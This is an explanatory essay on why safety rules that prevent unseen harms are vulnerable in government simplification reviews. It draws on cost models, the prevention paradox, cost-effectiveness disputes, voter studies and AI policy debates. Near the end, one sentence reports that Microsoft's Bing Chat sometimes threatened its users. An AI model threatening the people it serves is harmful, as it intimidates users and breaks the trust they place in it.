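# Why Safety Rules That Prevent Unseen Harms Are Vulnerable in Simplification Reviews

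## What a simplification review asks of a safety rule

Governments periodically review their rules to cut cost and complexity. In 2025 the United Kingdom did this with its fire-safety regulations for upholstered furniture, which set ignition tests so that a dropped cigarette is less likely to set a sofa alight. Manufacturers had to fix a permanent safety label to their products and, on many of them, add a display label for shoppers. Ministers abolished the display label. The UK government's *Technical annex* on its programme to cut paperwork puts the saving at about £2.6 million a year, based on about 10.5 million products at 25 pence a label.

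The fires that the regulations prevent can't be added up that way. When a cigarette lands on a sofa and goes out, nobody calls the fire brigade and no official records it. Chapman remarked in *The paradox of prevention* (2001) that doctors get gifts and long letters from the patients they treat, but few people feel grateful to a road safety committee for a crash they did not have. In the case of the furniture labels, the government reckoned that the permanent label already carried all the relevant information, so dropping the other label may not have reduced safety.

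In a simplification review, officials re-examine existing rules to cut cost or complexity. These rules usually include some precautionary obligations, duties that lawmakers imposed to prevent a harm that had not yet occurred, or that nobody had shown to occur. Reviewers ask what a rule has achieved, and for a precautionary obligation the best possible answer is that the harm did not occur.

People who favour simplification generally say they want to keep the protection and cut the paperwork. Geiser (2025), in *Cutting Red Tape, Preserving Standards*, advised the European Union to concentrate on rules with high costs and little benefit. That is sensible advice, but a reviewer can mistake a rule whose benefit is hard to see for one that has little benefit.

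### Four forms of review

The oldest form of review is the evaluation, in which officials ask, some years after a law takes effect, whether it did what it was meant to do and at what cost. The EU's institutions have agreed that all new legislation should include provisions for monitoring and evaluation, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The European Commission, the EU's executive, went further in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (April 2026), promising to use sunset clauses "where appropriate" so that some laws will lapse on a fixed date. Defenders of a law with a sunset clause need a majority to keep it, whereas opponents would otherwise need a majority to repeal it. The Commission also announced a "regulatory deep cleaning" of existing law in 12 areas during 2026 and 2027, including financial services, transport, digital rules, and health and food safety.

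A burden target sets how much cost must be cut in total, but not which rules should go. A government estimates what all its paperwork costs business, picks a percentage to cut, and has officials find the savings. The European Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all businesses and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones, which it expects to save €37.5 billion a year by the end of its term in 2029. By its own count, it had reached more than €22 billion by the end of July 2026, though that total appears to include proposals still before the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. The UK government also has a 25% target, equal to £5.6 billion a year out of an estimated £22.4 billion, but it left building safety out of the exercise.

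Offset rules tie new regulation to the removal of old regulation. The best-known current example is US Executive Order 14192, which President Donald Trump signed on January 31, 2025. *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025) requires a federal agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the law forbids this. Savings from at least ten old rules must also offset the cost of the new one. For fiscal year 2025, the net cost of all new rules, repeals included, had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, gives each agency a yearly cost allowance, which can be negative.

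The order defines regulation broadly enough to include guidance documents and memoranda. It exempts rules on the military, national and homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration, and the director may exempt others or waive the requirements in an emergency. Health and safety rules have no general exemption. The order also told the budget office to withdraw its 2023 instructions on how agencies should analyse regulations and return to the 2003 version.

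Omnibus laws are the fastest instrument. In the EU, an omnibus is a single proposal that amends several laws at once, usually in one policy area. The European Commission began using omnibuses for simplification in 2025 and had proposed twelve by June 2026, on subjects from farm payments and tyre labels to chemicals and artificial intelligence. The Commission's *Simplifying EU rules to support competitiveness* (2026) describes the aim as reducing burden while keeping social, environmental and consumer protection high. Critics object mainly to the speed. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) accepts that an omnibus can be useful for tidying up, but argues that the Commission has used it to make substantive changes with limited consultation and no full study of the consequences. The Commission responded, in the case of its digital package,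 that the amendments were targeted and technical and left no real alternatives to compare.

The forms overlap in practice. The omnibuses are the Commission's main means of reaching its burden target, and evaluations supply material for future omnibuses. But an evaluation starts from what a law was meant to achieve, whereas a target or an offset rule starts from what the law costs.

### Counting the burden

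To put a figure on that cost, European governments mostly use a method called the Standard Cost Model. The European Commission (2009) explained it as a price multiplied by a quantity. The price is what one required action costs a firm: the hourly cost of the employee, overheads included, times the hours the action takes. The quantity is the number of firms times the number of occasions each year. The UK government uses the same formula:

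*yearly burden = (hourly cost × hours) × (number of firms × times per year)*

In an invented example, a country requires 2,000 firms to check their industrial boilers once a year and file a report. The work takes an engineer five hours at £40 an hour, so each firm spends £200 and the burden estimate for the whole rule is £400,000 a year. If the government asks for a report every second year instead, it can claim a saving of £200,000 a year. Neither total depends on how many explosions the checks prevent.

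The formula measures paperwork reasonably well, but it also leaves out some costs. The UK version excludes what the government calls second-order effects, such as changes in behaviour. If a manufacturer gives up on a new boiler design because the reporting looks too troublesome, the total does not include that loss.

An impact assessment, an official study of a proposal's expected costs and benefits compared with alternatives, is supposed to supply the rest. For the boiler rule, it would have to cover how often boilers explode, what would happen if the rule disappeared, and whether checking only the older boilers would achieve nearly as much for less. In the EU, a quality-control body called the Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines these assessments before the Commission makes its proposal. Under the Commission's own handbook, which the Jacques Delors Centre quotes, officials should set any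 estimate of savings beside an assessment of indirect costs and of benefits, so that the savings do not reduce what the rule was achieving. But under the procedure the Commission set out in April 2026, an exceptionally urgent proposal can go ahead with a shorter analytical paper instead, which officials may publish up to three months afterwards.

### Harm that nobody can point to

A safety rule's benefits are hard to count when it prevents unseen harm, meaning harm that no one can point to. Harm can go unseen in three main ways.

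One kind of unseen harm is the rare disaster that a rule prevents. It would be enormous and easy to see if it happened, but it is unlikely to happen during the period a review covers. If a dam would fail once in a hundred years without inspections, a review after five years will probably find no failure, whether or not the dam was inspected.

Another kind of unseen harm is spread thinly over many people. A pollutant that kills one person in 100,000 each year would cause 600 deaths a year in a country of 60 million. But the deaths would happen in different hospitals under ordinary diagnoses, and no doctor could say which patients would have lived in cleaner air. Only a statistical comparison of large groups would reveal them, and that requires someone to have collected the data.

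Asbestos is the standard example of a harm that appears late, since the cancers it causes typically emerge decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. Anyone who reviewed an asbestos rule after five years would have found its whole cost but almost none of its benefit.

A dam that has not burst has not yet hurt anybody. But when harm is spread thinly or appears late, and there is no rule or the rule isn't working, people may already be falling ill even though a review would find no official record of it.

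### Why a record can be clean

A clean record is a period with no recorded incident of the kind a rule is meant to prevent. Suppose the boiler rule has gone ten years without a recorded explosion. At least four explanations fit this record.

The rule may work because engineers find and repair cracks during the yearly check. If so, explosions would follow some time after the checks stopped. Alternatively, the hazard may have been small all along. Suppose modern boilers have automatic pressure valves and hardly ever explode, whether or not anyone inspects them. Then firms have spent £4 million over the decade without making anyone safer.

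A third possibility is that boilers did explode but the explosions are missing from the file. Owners may have reported them as ordinary fires, or reported nothing for fear of a fine. In that case the rule is failing, and it seems to work only because the records are poor. The remedy would be better reporting, and perhaps a stricter or different rule.

Finally, the rule may exist only on paper, because firms ignored it, inspectors never visited, or it had not yet taken effect. Repeal would then change very little in the short run. A clean record is most informative about the hazard in this case, provided that accidents would have become known. Ten years without checks or explosions is some evidence that boilers are safe by themselves, but no evidence of how well the checks would work.

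The explanations can also be true together, in any proportion. A rule might halve a risk that was modest to begin with, in an industry where a third of firms comply. A reviewer would most like to know the base rate, which is how often the harm would occur without the rule, but cannot work it out from the clean record alone.

### Two paradoxes that people confuse

Two ideas from disaster planning and public health come up constantly in this debate, often under each other's names.

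In the preparedness paradox, people prepare well for a danger, see little damage, and wrongly conclude that the danger was small. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, which many remember as a false alarm although programmers spent years repairing software before the date. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in an epidemic. Nearly everyone knows someone with a common cold, which nobody tries to suppress. But if a disease sends many of its victims to hospital, and hospitals have few beds, the authorities have to keep infections very low. Most people then do not know anyone who is ill, so the measures look most exaggerated where they have succeeded.

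Contreras and colleagues call this the "prevention paradox". *COVID-19*, a 2020 article on health policy, likewise treats the hidden benefits of lockdowns as an instance of "Rose's prevention paradox". But Geoffrey Rose, the British epidemiologist who introduced the term in 1981, used it to mean that a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day, for example, would have arrived safely without it. Rose's figures on Down's syndrome show the arithmetic behind this. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of all cases. Mothers of 40 and over had a far higher individual risk but accounted for only 13% of cases.

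Better evidence can cure the preparedness paradox, at least in principle, because someone who learns what would have happened without the precautions can correct the mistake. Rose's paradox involves no mistake. Everyone may know and believe the figures and still find the rule a nuisance, because each person's share of the benefit really is tiny. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) restates Rose's argument and notes that public support may be weak for this reason. A safety rule can have both problems at once.

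The preparedness paradox also does not prove that any particular precaution was worthwhile. An official can invoke it to defend a useless rule as easily as a vital one, and in both cases the critic will find no record of harm.

### The EU AI Act

Artificial intelligence is a current test case, because lawmakers wrote rules for it before most of the harms they had in mind had been recorded. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Its main safety and rights requirements apply to systems it considers high-risk because of their use, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams, score credit, assist in surgery or run critical infrastructure. Their developers have to manage risks, check the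 quality of training data, keep logs and technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, before any firm had to comply, the Commission proposed postponing them, and the resulting omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026.

### Where the two sides part

People who want evidence of every rule's benefit and people who would rather keep precautions in place can agree that a clean record has several possible explanations. They disagree about whether, while the right explanation is unknown, a rule's defenders should have to prove that it prevents something or its opponents should have to show that the hazard is small. The answer depends partly on how often the accident would be expected without the rule. Ten years without an accident mean a lot if it used to happen every year, but very little if it might happen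 once a century. The answer also depends partly on whether officials look for benefits as hard as they look for costs.

Experience can help with some of this. Governments have loosened rules on chemicals, banks and aircraft, and have sometimes restored them, so researchers can study what followed, how quickly, and whether anyone could undo the damage. It also matters whether analysts can estimate harms that did not happen, or learn enough from near misses, to give reviewers evidence for judging a rule.

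## The case for requiring rules to show a benefit

Many people who want safety rules to show a benefit do not oppose safety rules. John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2001 to 2006, argues in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008) that comparing benefits with costs helped to protect valuable safety rules inside a pro-business administration. The economist Kip Viscusi, in his part of *Health and Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, DeMuth and Burnley, 1994), criticised the early Reagan administration for seeking relief from regulation when the country needed better regulation. Both think that a government that keeps rules without checking what they achieve will end up with more deaths than necessary.

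### A defence that nothing could disprove

Suppose an official defends a rule requiring yearly boiler checks. If no boilers explode, the official can say the checks are working, and if some do, that there should be more checks. The official can use either outcome to justify keeping the rule. A government that accepted this reasoning could never repeal any safety rule, and its rulebook would only grow.

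Anyone who wanted to repeal a rule would have to show that no harm would follow. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this kind of task in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Critics of new technology wanted proof that it was safe before anyone used it. Wildavsky wrote that trying to prove that no harm will occur is "extremely expensive", because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Removing an old rule on those terms would be just as hard.

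This is a good argument against one way of defending a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is useless. The official could also count the cracks engineers found, or compare the number of explosions with that in a neighbouring country that has no checks. That evidence might weaken the case for the rule, since the engineers may have found nothing and the neighbour's boilers may be just as safe. If the rule's defenders say beforehand which results would change their minds, a reviewer can test their claim.

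Critics of the rule can make the same mistake. Someone might take ten years without an explosion as proof that the checks are unnecessary, and then take an explosion as proof that they don't work. Nothing that happened to boilers would change that person's mind either. It is hardest to tell whether a rule works when every country has it, or when the disaster would be the first of its kind, because there is nothing to compare.

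### Costs that nobody sees

Rules can also do harm that is hard to see. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of "drug lag" in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). Requiring long trials protects patients from dangerous medicines but also delays good ones. Some patients die waiting, and their families may never learn that a treatment was on its way. Sunstein makes a similar point about genetically modified crops, which might provide cheaper and healthier food in poor countries. The loss is even harder to notice when a rule keeps a product from being built at all, because nobody has ever used it.

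Critics add that officials have a personal reason to be too careful. If a regulator approves a drug that kills 20 people, newspapers print the victims' names and legislators want to know who signed the approval. If the regulator instead delays a drug for two years and 2,000 people die whom it would have saved, hardly anyone blames the regulator, so an official who wants to avoid trouble will ask for another trial.

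Sunstein's article is about how people think rather than officials' careers, but it helps explain why the public might react this way. People dislike a loss much more than they like a gain of the same size, so they give more weight to the harm a new drug does than to the good it could have done. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, air travel frightens people more than heat waves do, although heat waves can be a serious danger.

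Fear of blame probably makes officials cautious about drugs and aircraft, where it is clear when an accident happened and who was harmed. It is less likely to make them cautious about a pollutant that causes cancer 30 years later, because nobody can trace a particular death to the official who allowed it. That official may hear mainly from the firms that would have to pay for a filter. Fear of blame can therefore produce too much regulation of one hazard and too little of another. Sunstein mentions a related defence of precaution, that governments neglect risks that won't show up in the short run, and finds it plausible in some settings.

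### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein mainly criticizes the precautionary principle, which says that governments should avoid steps that create a risk of harm until there is clear evidence of safety. He does not object to the weak version, which holds only that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with the activity.

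In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because it forbids everything, including doing nothing. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Under the limit then in force, 50 parts per billion, the worst-case estimate was more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that money could also cause deaths, because it leaves people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the new limit might kill nearly 30 people. Higher water bills might also drive some households to private wells, which contain more arsenic. A government that wanted to avoid every possible risk could therefore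 neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone.

A simplification review has the same difficulty, since repealing a rule and keeping it both carry some risk. That is a good reason to compare the risks, but not to prefer repeal. Most precautionary obligations can be defended without the strong version. Someone can support boiler checks because boilers are dangerous and the checks are cheap, without believing that governments should regulate every conceivable risk. Sunstein himself wanted governments to pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes.

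The claim that compliance costs kill people is the weakest part of the argument. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Risks in the Modern World*, credits Wildavsky with a minimum test based on it: a safety rule must save more people than it kills. But the estimates Sunstein cites for the compliance costs that lead to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, and he doesn't endorse any of them. The economist Frank Ackerman points out in *The Unbearable Lightness of Regulatory Costs* (2006) that death rates fall during recessions, whereas one would expect them to rise if lower incomes quickly led to more deaths.

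Ackerman also thinks that many rules cost too little to have such effects. For the Nordic governments, he directed a study of REACH, the EU law that makes firms register chemicals and test them for safety. The study estimated that registration and testing would cost €3.5 billion over eleven years, or less than one euro per person per year. Consultants for a German industry federation had predicted severe damage to the economy. Their figures for registration and testing were only slightly higher, but by Ackerman's calculation they had assumed that indirect costs would be 650 times as large.

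### What the money could do elsewhere

A rule may save lives and still be a poor choice if the same money could save many more lives elsewhere. The best-known figures on this come from Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. They collected published economic analyses of ways to prevent early death in the United States, from vaccinations and advice on quitting smoking to aircraft safety and limits on benzene. They revised many of the original estimates to fit common definitions, so that the results could be compared, and calculated each measure's net cost per year of life saved.

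The list contained 587 interventions. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $42,000, but it varied greatly between types of intervention:

| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |

At those medians, the money that buys one year of life through toxin control would buy almost 150 through medicine. In a later study of 185 interventions, Tengs and Graham calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving its existing spending to where it did the most good, or save as many lives as before for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the failure to do this "statistical murder".

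Viscusi and a fellow economist, Ted Gayer, drew similar conclusions about federal rules in *Safety at Any Price?* (2002). They blamed part of the problem on the way agencies estimate risk. An agency that isn't sure how dangerous a substance is will often choose a high figure for each thing it doesn't know, then multiply the figures. If three of them are each double the true value, the estimated risk will be eight times too high. Agencies therefore tend to exaggerate the hazards they understand least, and may spend money on them that would save more lives elsewhere.

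In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling found serious faults in how people used Tengs and Graham's results. She went back to the sources to check which measures the government had adopted. Nine of the ten most expensive interventions in the 1995 study were toxin controls, and no agency had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never even been proposed. Of the 90 environmental measures in the later study, 79 never took effect, often because the Environmental Protection Agency had rejected them.

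This matters a great deal for the figure of 60,200 lives, because a rule that doesn't exist has no spending to move elsewhere. Yet Tengs had said that the later study assumed no implementation for only 20 of its 185 interventions. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the environmental rules that never took effect as at least partly in force. Tengs explained that, according to experts the researchers had consulted, some firms had adopted such controls voluntarily. Heinzerling found this hard to believe of measures that cost millions of dollars per life saved.

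She also objected that the studies counted only deaths, so a chemical rule got no credit for preventing infertility, lung disease or damage to wildlife. The studies also discounted future years of life by 5% annually, which makes a year of life 42 years from now worth about an eighth of a year today. Because many cancers appear decades after exposure, this especially lowers the measured benefit of toxin controls.

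Tengs's *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article* (2002) addressed each criticism. According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs argued that many medical and safety measures also have uncounted benefits, and that an expert panel on health economics had endorsed discounting. Heinzerling accepted the first point, but answered that leaving out benefits disadvantages environmental rules more because they almost always protect ecosystems as well as people. She thought discounting was a moral choice that no panel of experts could settle.

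Even without the 60,200 figure, there is good evidence that some ways of saving lives cost far more than others. But the studies are poor evidence that existing regulation was to blame. According to Heinzerling, changes in medicine would have saved over half of the lives that Tengs and Graham hoped to save, while rearranging the Environmental Protection Agency's own rules would have produced less than 2% of the gain. Any simplification review also faces a practical problem, because when a government repeals a costly rule, the firms that were paying for it keep the money and are unlikely to spend it on vaccinations.

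The same method can show that a government has too few safety rules. Viscusi and Gayer reported that most estimates of what Americans would pay to prevent one death lay between $3 million and $8 million. The aviation rules on their list cost no more than $2.2 million per life saved, adjusted for the years each person would gain. Viscusi and Gayer suggested that aviation regulators might not be ambitious enough.

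### Learning from mistakes

The arguments so far require someone to estimate a rule's benefits. Wildavsky doubted that anyone could foresee enough to do this well for new technology. A society can deal with danger by anticipation, preventing harm before it happens, or by resilience, the ability to recover and learn afterwards. He thought modern societies relied too much on anticipation.

Wildavsky argued that people can imagine far more disasters than will ever occur, and that a country that tries to prevent all of them will use up the money and skill it needs for the one it failed to imagine. It will also learn less, because early versions of a machine are rarely reliable and engineers improve them by seeing what goes wrong. A ban on risky trials leaves the faults undiscovered. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed a test that allowed no errors. He preferred to guard against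 the most likely or most dangerous events and to keep a variety of technologies, so that a failure in one would not be a catastrophe.

Wildavsky thought some prevention was necessary. He wrote that relying entirely on resilience would overload a society's ability to respond, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the energy industry. According to the publisher's summary of his later book, *Searching for Safety*, society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, although resilience is usually better.

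Trial and error works well when people notice an error quickly and can survive it. Engineers can learn from a burst boiler within weeks. With asbestos, the first trial lasted decades, and by the time doctors recognised the error, millions more people had breathed in the fibres. Wildavsky thought early mistakes harmed the pioneers, but many of the people harmed by asbestos were workers who had not chosen to take part in an experiment. His argument is therefore strongest against rules for accidents that are visible and limited, and much weaker when harm is hard to notice or impossible to reverse.

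### Calls for evidence in AI policy

With artificial intelligence, the demand for evidence has mostly come before governments regulate rather than years afterwards. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a version of this demand in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, writing about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying it is "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of a disaster from such a system, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative figures about future AI.

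They have a point that a cost-benefit calculation based on an invented probability is falsely precise. But the lack of data undermines a low estimate as much as a high one. A reviewer who leaves the risk out of the calculation has in effect set its probability at zero, with no more past data to support that figure than someone who sets it at 10%.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, asks for more than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He wants governments to rely on existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. California Governor Gavin Newsom also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047.

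The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more limited position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies, so a government would need much more evidence to ban a kind of AI system than to ask its developer some questions. They also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and wanted policymakers to look into transparency requirements. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and another group of co-authors asked how policy could help produce evidence faster.

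A transparency duty could do badly in a simplification review, even though people who want evidence might be the first to support it. Filling in a report takes time that officials can count, and it doesn't prevent an accident by itself. The main benefit is what other people learn from the report, which may not be much for years. Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 article as too vague about when there would be enough evidence to act, and warn that a high standard of proof can delay the rules that would help to supply the evidence.

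The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo is concerned more with the burden of an existing law than with speculative disasters. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the EU's AI Act over-regulates and that its duties for high-risk systems are too demanding. The 2026 omnibus postponed those duties, but Raposo calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time, leaving the main problem unsolved. Someone who wanted more evidence before deciding might welcome the delay, but nobody can measure what the duties cost or prevent in practice until they apply.

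## The case for keeping precautionary rules with a clean record

People who want to keep precautionary rules can accept much of what Sunstein and Wildavsky wrote about the drawbacks of too much caution. But they worry that those conducting a simplification review hear far more about what a rule costs than about the harm it prevents, and that nobody may be able to correct a mistaken repeal.

### Who turns up at the review

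Suppose a rule makes five chemical companies filter a solvent out of their waste water, at a cost of £2 million a year each. Ten million people drink from the river, and the cleaner water is worth £3 a year to each of them. The rule costs £10 million a year and brings £30 million of benefit, so the government should keep it. But each company could spend £200,000 on lawyers and consultants to fight the rule and still come out well ahead if it won, while hardly any resident would give up an afternoon to defend a benefit worth £3.

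The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a small group may each gain enough to make the effort worthwhile, but in a large group one person's effort makes almost no difference and everyone benefits whether they helped or not, so most people leave the work to others. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), considered how a rule that burdens a few and benefits many ever becomes law. He thought someone had to rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s.

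By the time a rule is reviewed, the scandal that prompted it may be ten years old, and the person who campaigned for it may have moved on. Companies, meanwhile, have paid for filters every year and can document the costs. If the rule has worked, there are also no new victims to give evidence. Families who lose someone in an explosion often form an association and speak at inquiries. Families spared that loss usually don't know the rule protected them, so they don't organize to defend it.

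Businesses have a stronger incentive to point out the unseen costs that Sunstein describes than the harms that rules prevent. Patients who would benefit from a delayed drug may not know it, but the manufacturer does, and it has every reason to complain about the delay. Few businesses other than filter makers earn anything when a rule prevents a poisoning.

There are exceptions. Environmental groups and trade unions do answer consultations, and a company that has already bought its filters may want to keep a rule that new competitors would have to follow. The five companies' opposition gives officials a reason to look for benefits themselves, but it doesn't show that the rule is good, because the companies would lobby just as hard against a useless one.

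### What voters reward

If voters rewarded politicians for preventing harm, elections might make up for the people missing from the review. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with US federal spending on natural disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They examined whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, using data from more than 3,000 counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings.

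Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share, although only payments to individuals seemed to matter. Preparedness spending had no significant effect. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of spending on preparedness. When this spending rose by 1% ($6.7 million) over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by 0.105% ($49.4 million). Each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in that cycle. Including savings in later cycles, with an allowance for interest and for defences wearing out, brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

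This estimate is rough, and its standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the savings in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra also point out that an extra dollar would probably achieve less than the average dollar, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

One possible reason for the voters' indifference is that they can't see what a flood would have done without the levee. Healy and Malhotra suggest this but don't test it. They did find that voters responded about equally to relief in the final year before an election and to relief over three years, so short memories probably aren't the explanation. They also mention airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which passengers see every time they fly, as prevention that governments almost certainly did not neglect.

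Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. Healy and Malhotra had studied election results without asking voters what they wanted. Gilens and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 Americans, and Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. Survey answers don't commit respondents to anything, but ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues think voters may simply hear less about prevention, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news.

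Both findings can be true. People may value prevention in general and still fail to defend a particular levee or safety rule they have never heard of. But the studies are about public spending, whereas firms are usually the first to pay for a safety rule, so the findings apply to simplification reviews only by analogy.

### When voters have reason to be suspicious

Better publicity would not solve the problem if voters already knew that prevention was worthwhile. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention. The voters re-elect them anyway, and would punish anyone who spent more, because they don't know the politicians' motives. In *Climate Games*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) attribute the problem to voters' fear of corruption. Before a storm, it is hard to tell whether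 a town needs a new seawall or whether the mayor's friend owns the construction company, while after a flood anyone can see which houses need rebuilding.

Suppose one town in ten needs a seawall. Of 100 mayors, 80 are honest and would build one only if their town needed it, while the other 20 are crooked and would build one anywhere. Eight honest mayors and 20 crooked ones would then build walls, so voters who can't judge whether their town needs a wall would reasonably conclude that a mayor who builds one is probably a crook. Once mayors realise this, the honest ones stop building even where the danger is real, and the crooked ones who want to stay in office stop too. Voters re-elect nearly everyone, although they know that some towns lack protection.

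Andrews and colleagues tested this kind of suspicion in an experiment. Four players had to pay for a levee or lose their money in an imaginary flood, and only a fifth player, the leader, knew the price. When the leader had nothing to gain from exaggerating, 32% of players believed a claim that the levee cost the maximum amount, compared with 20% when the leader could keep a quarter of any overpayment. Fewer players also paid their full share when the leader could profit. The experiment is weak evidence about real elections because players could earn at most $27, but some players noticed that the leader could profit from prevention.

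Safety rules also benefit groups other than the public, such as inspectors who charge fees and established firms that want to keep newcomers out, which complicates the case for precaution. Citizens and reviewers who know this have good reason to want evidence before supporting a rule. Publishing what the inspectors found might help persuade them, but telling them that prevention is valuable won't help much.

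### Safety as a dynamic non-event

A reviewer can misread a clean record even if they never meet a lobbyist. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" in *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), and safety researchers have since applied the phrase to safety. Air traffic controllers prevent collisions by changing the speeds and heights of aircraft all day, but an outsider who looks only at the result will see nothing happening.

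If Weick is right, a factory has to keep working to maintain a clean safety record. Its boilers are safe this year because an engineer replaced the valves that had worn out. If the government repealed the yearly check, the boilers would not become dangerous immediately. Several more years might pass without an accident while the valves wore out and the experienced engineers retired, and officials could take those years as proof that the repeal was right.

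Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth, in 1986. They argue that the earlier successes helped lead people to neglect safety warnings.

Weick's idea doesn't justify keeping every rule. If firms fill in a boiler safety form that nobody reads, the boilers will be just as safe without it. A reviewer can tell whether a boiler check is useful by asking how many valves engineers replace because of it.

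### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Repealing a useful rule may cause cancers that no later government can prevent, while keeping a useless one wastes money only until someone repeals it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be worth paying to avoid an irreversible step when better information is on the way, even for a decision-maker with no special dislike of risk.

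Suppose a rule costs £10 million a year, and officials are deciding what to do about it for the next ten years. They think there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real, in which case repeal would soon cause £900 million of permanent damage. Repealing the rule now would save £100 million and cause £90 million of damage on average, so repeal looks £10 million better than keeping the rule.

Now suppose a one-year study could settle whether the hazard is real. If officials keep the rule for that year, they have a 90% chance of being able to repeal it safely and save £90 million over the remaining nine years. That is worth £81 million on average, minus the cost of the study, so waiting is much better than repealing at once.

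Waiting helps only if someone does the study. Otherwise, officials will know no more after a year than they did before, and firms will have spent another £10 million. The argument is also weaker when waiting itself does permanent harm, as it does to patients who die before a drug reaches them.

### Missing evidence about AI

Casper and colleagues think governments can't rely on the necessary AI research happening by itself, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, although other researchers could have learned from one.

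Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A researcher can quickly check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it not to. It is harder to detect any subtler associations that remain, or to predict in a laboratory how a system will affect society. Researchers may also overlook unfamiliar problems. Casper and colleagues mention India, where unfair treatment often follows divisions of caste, religion and language that Western research on fairness tends to miss.

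Companies also do much of the research themselves. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues add that the 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that the article did not list.

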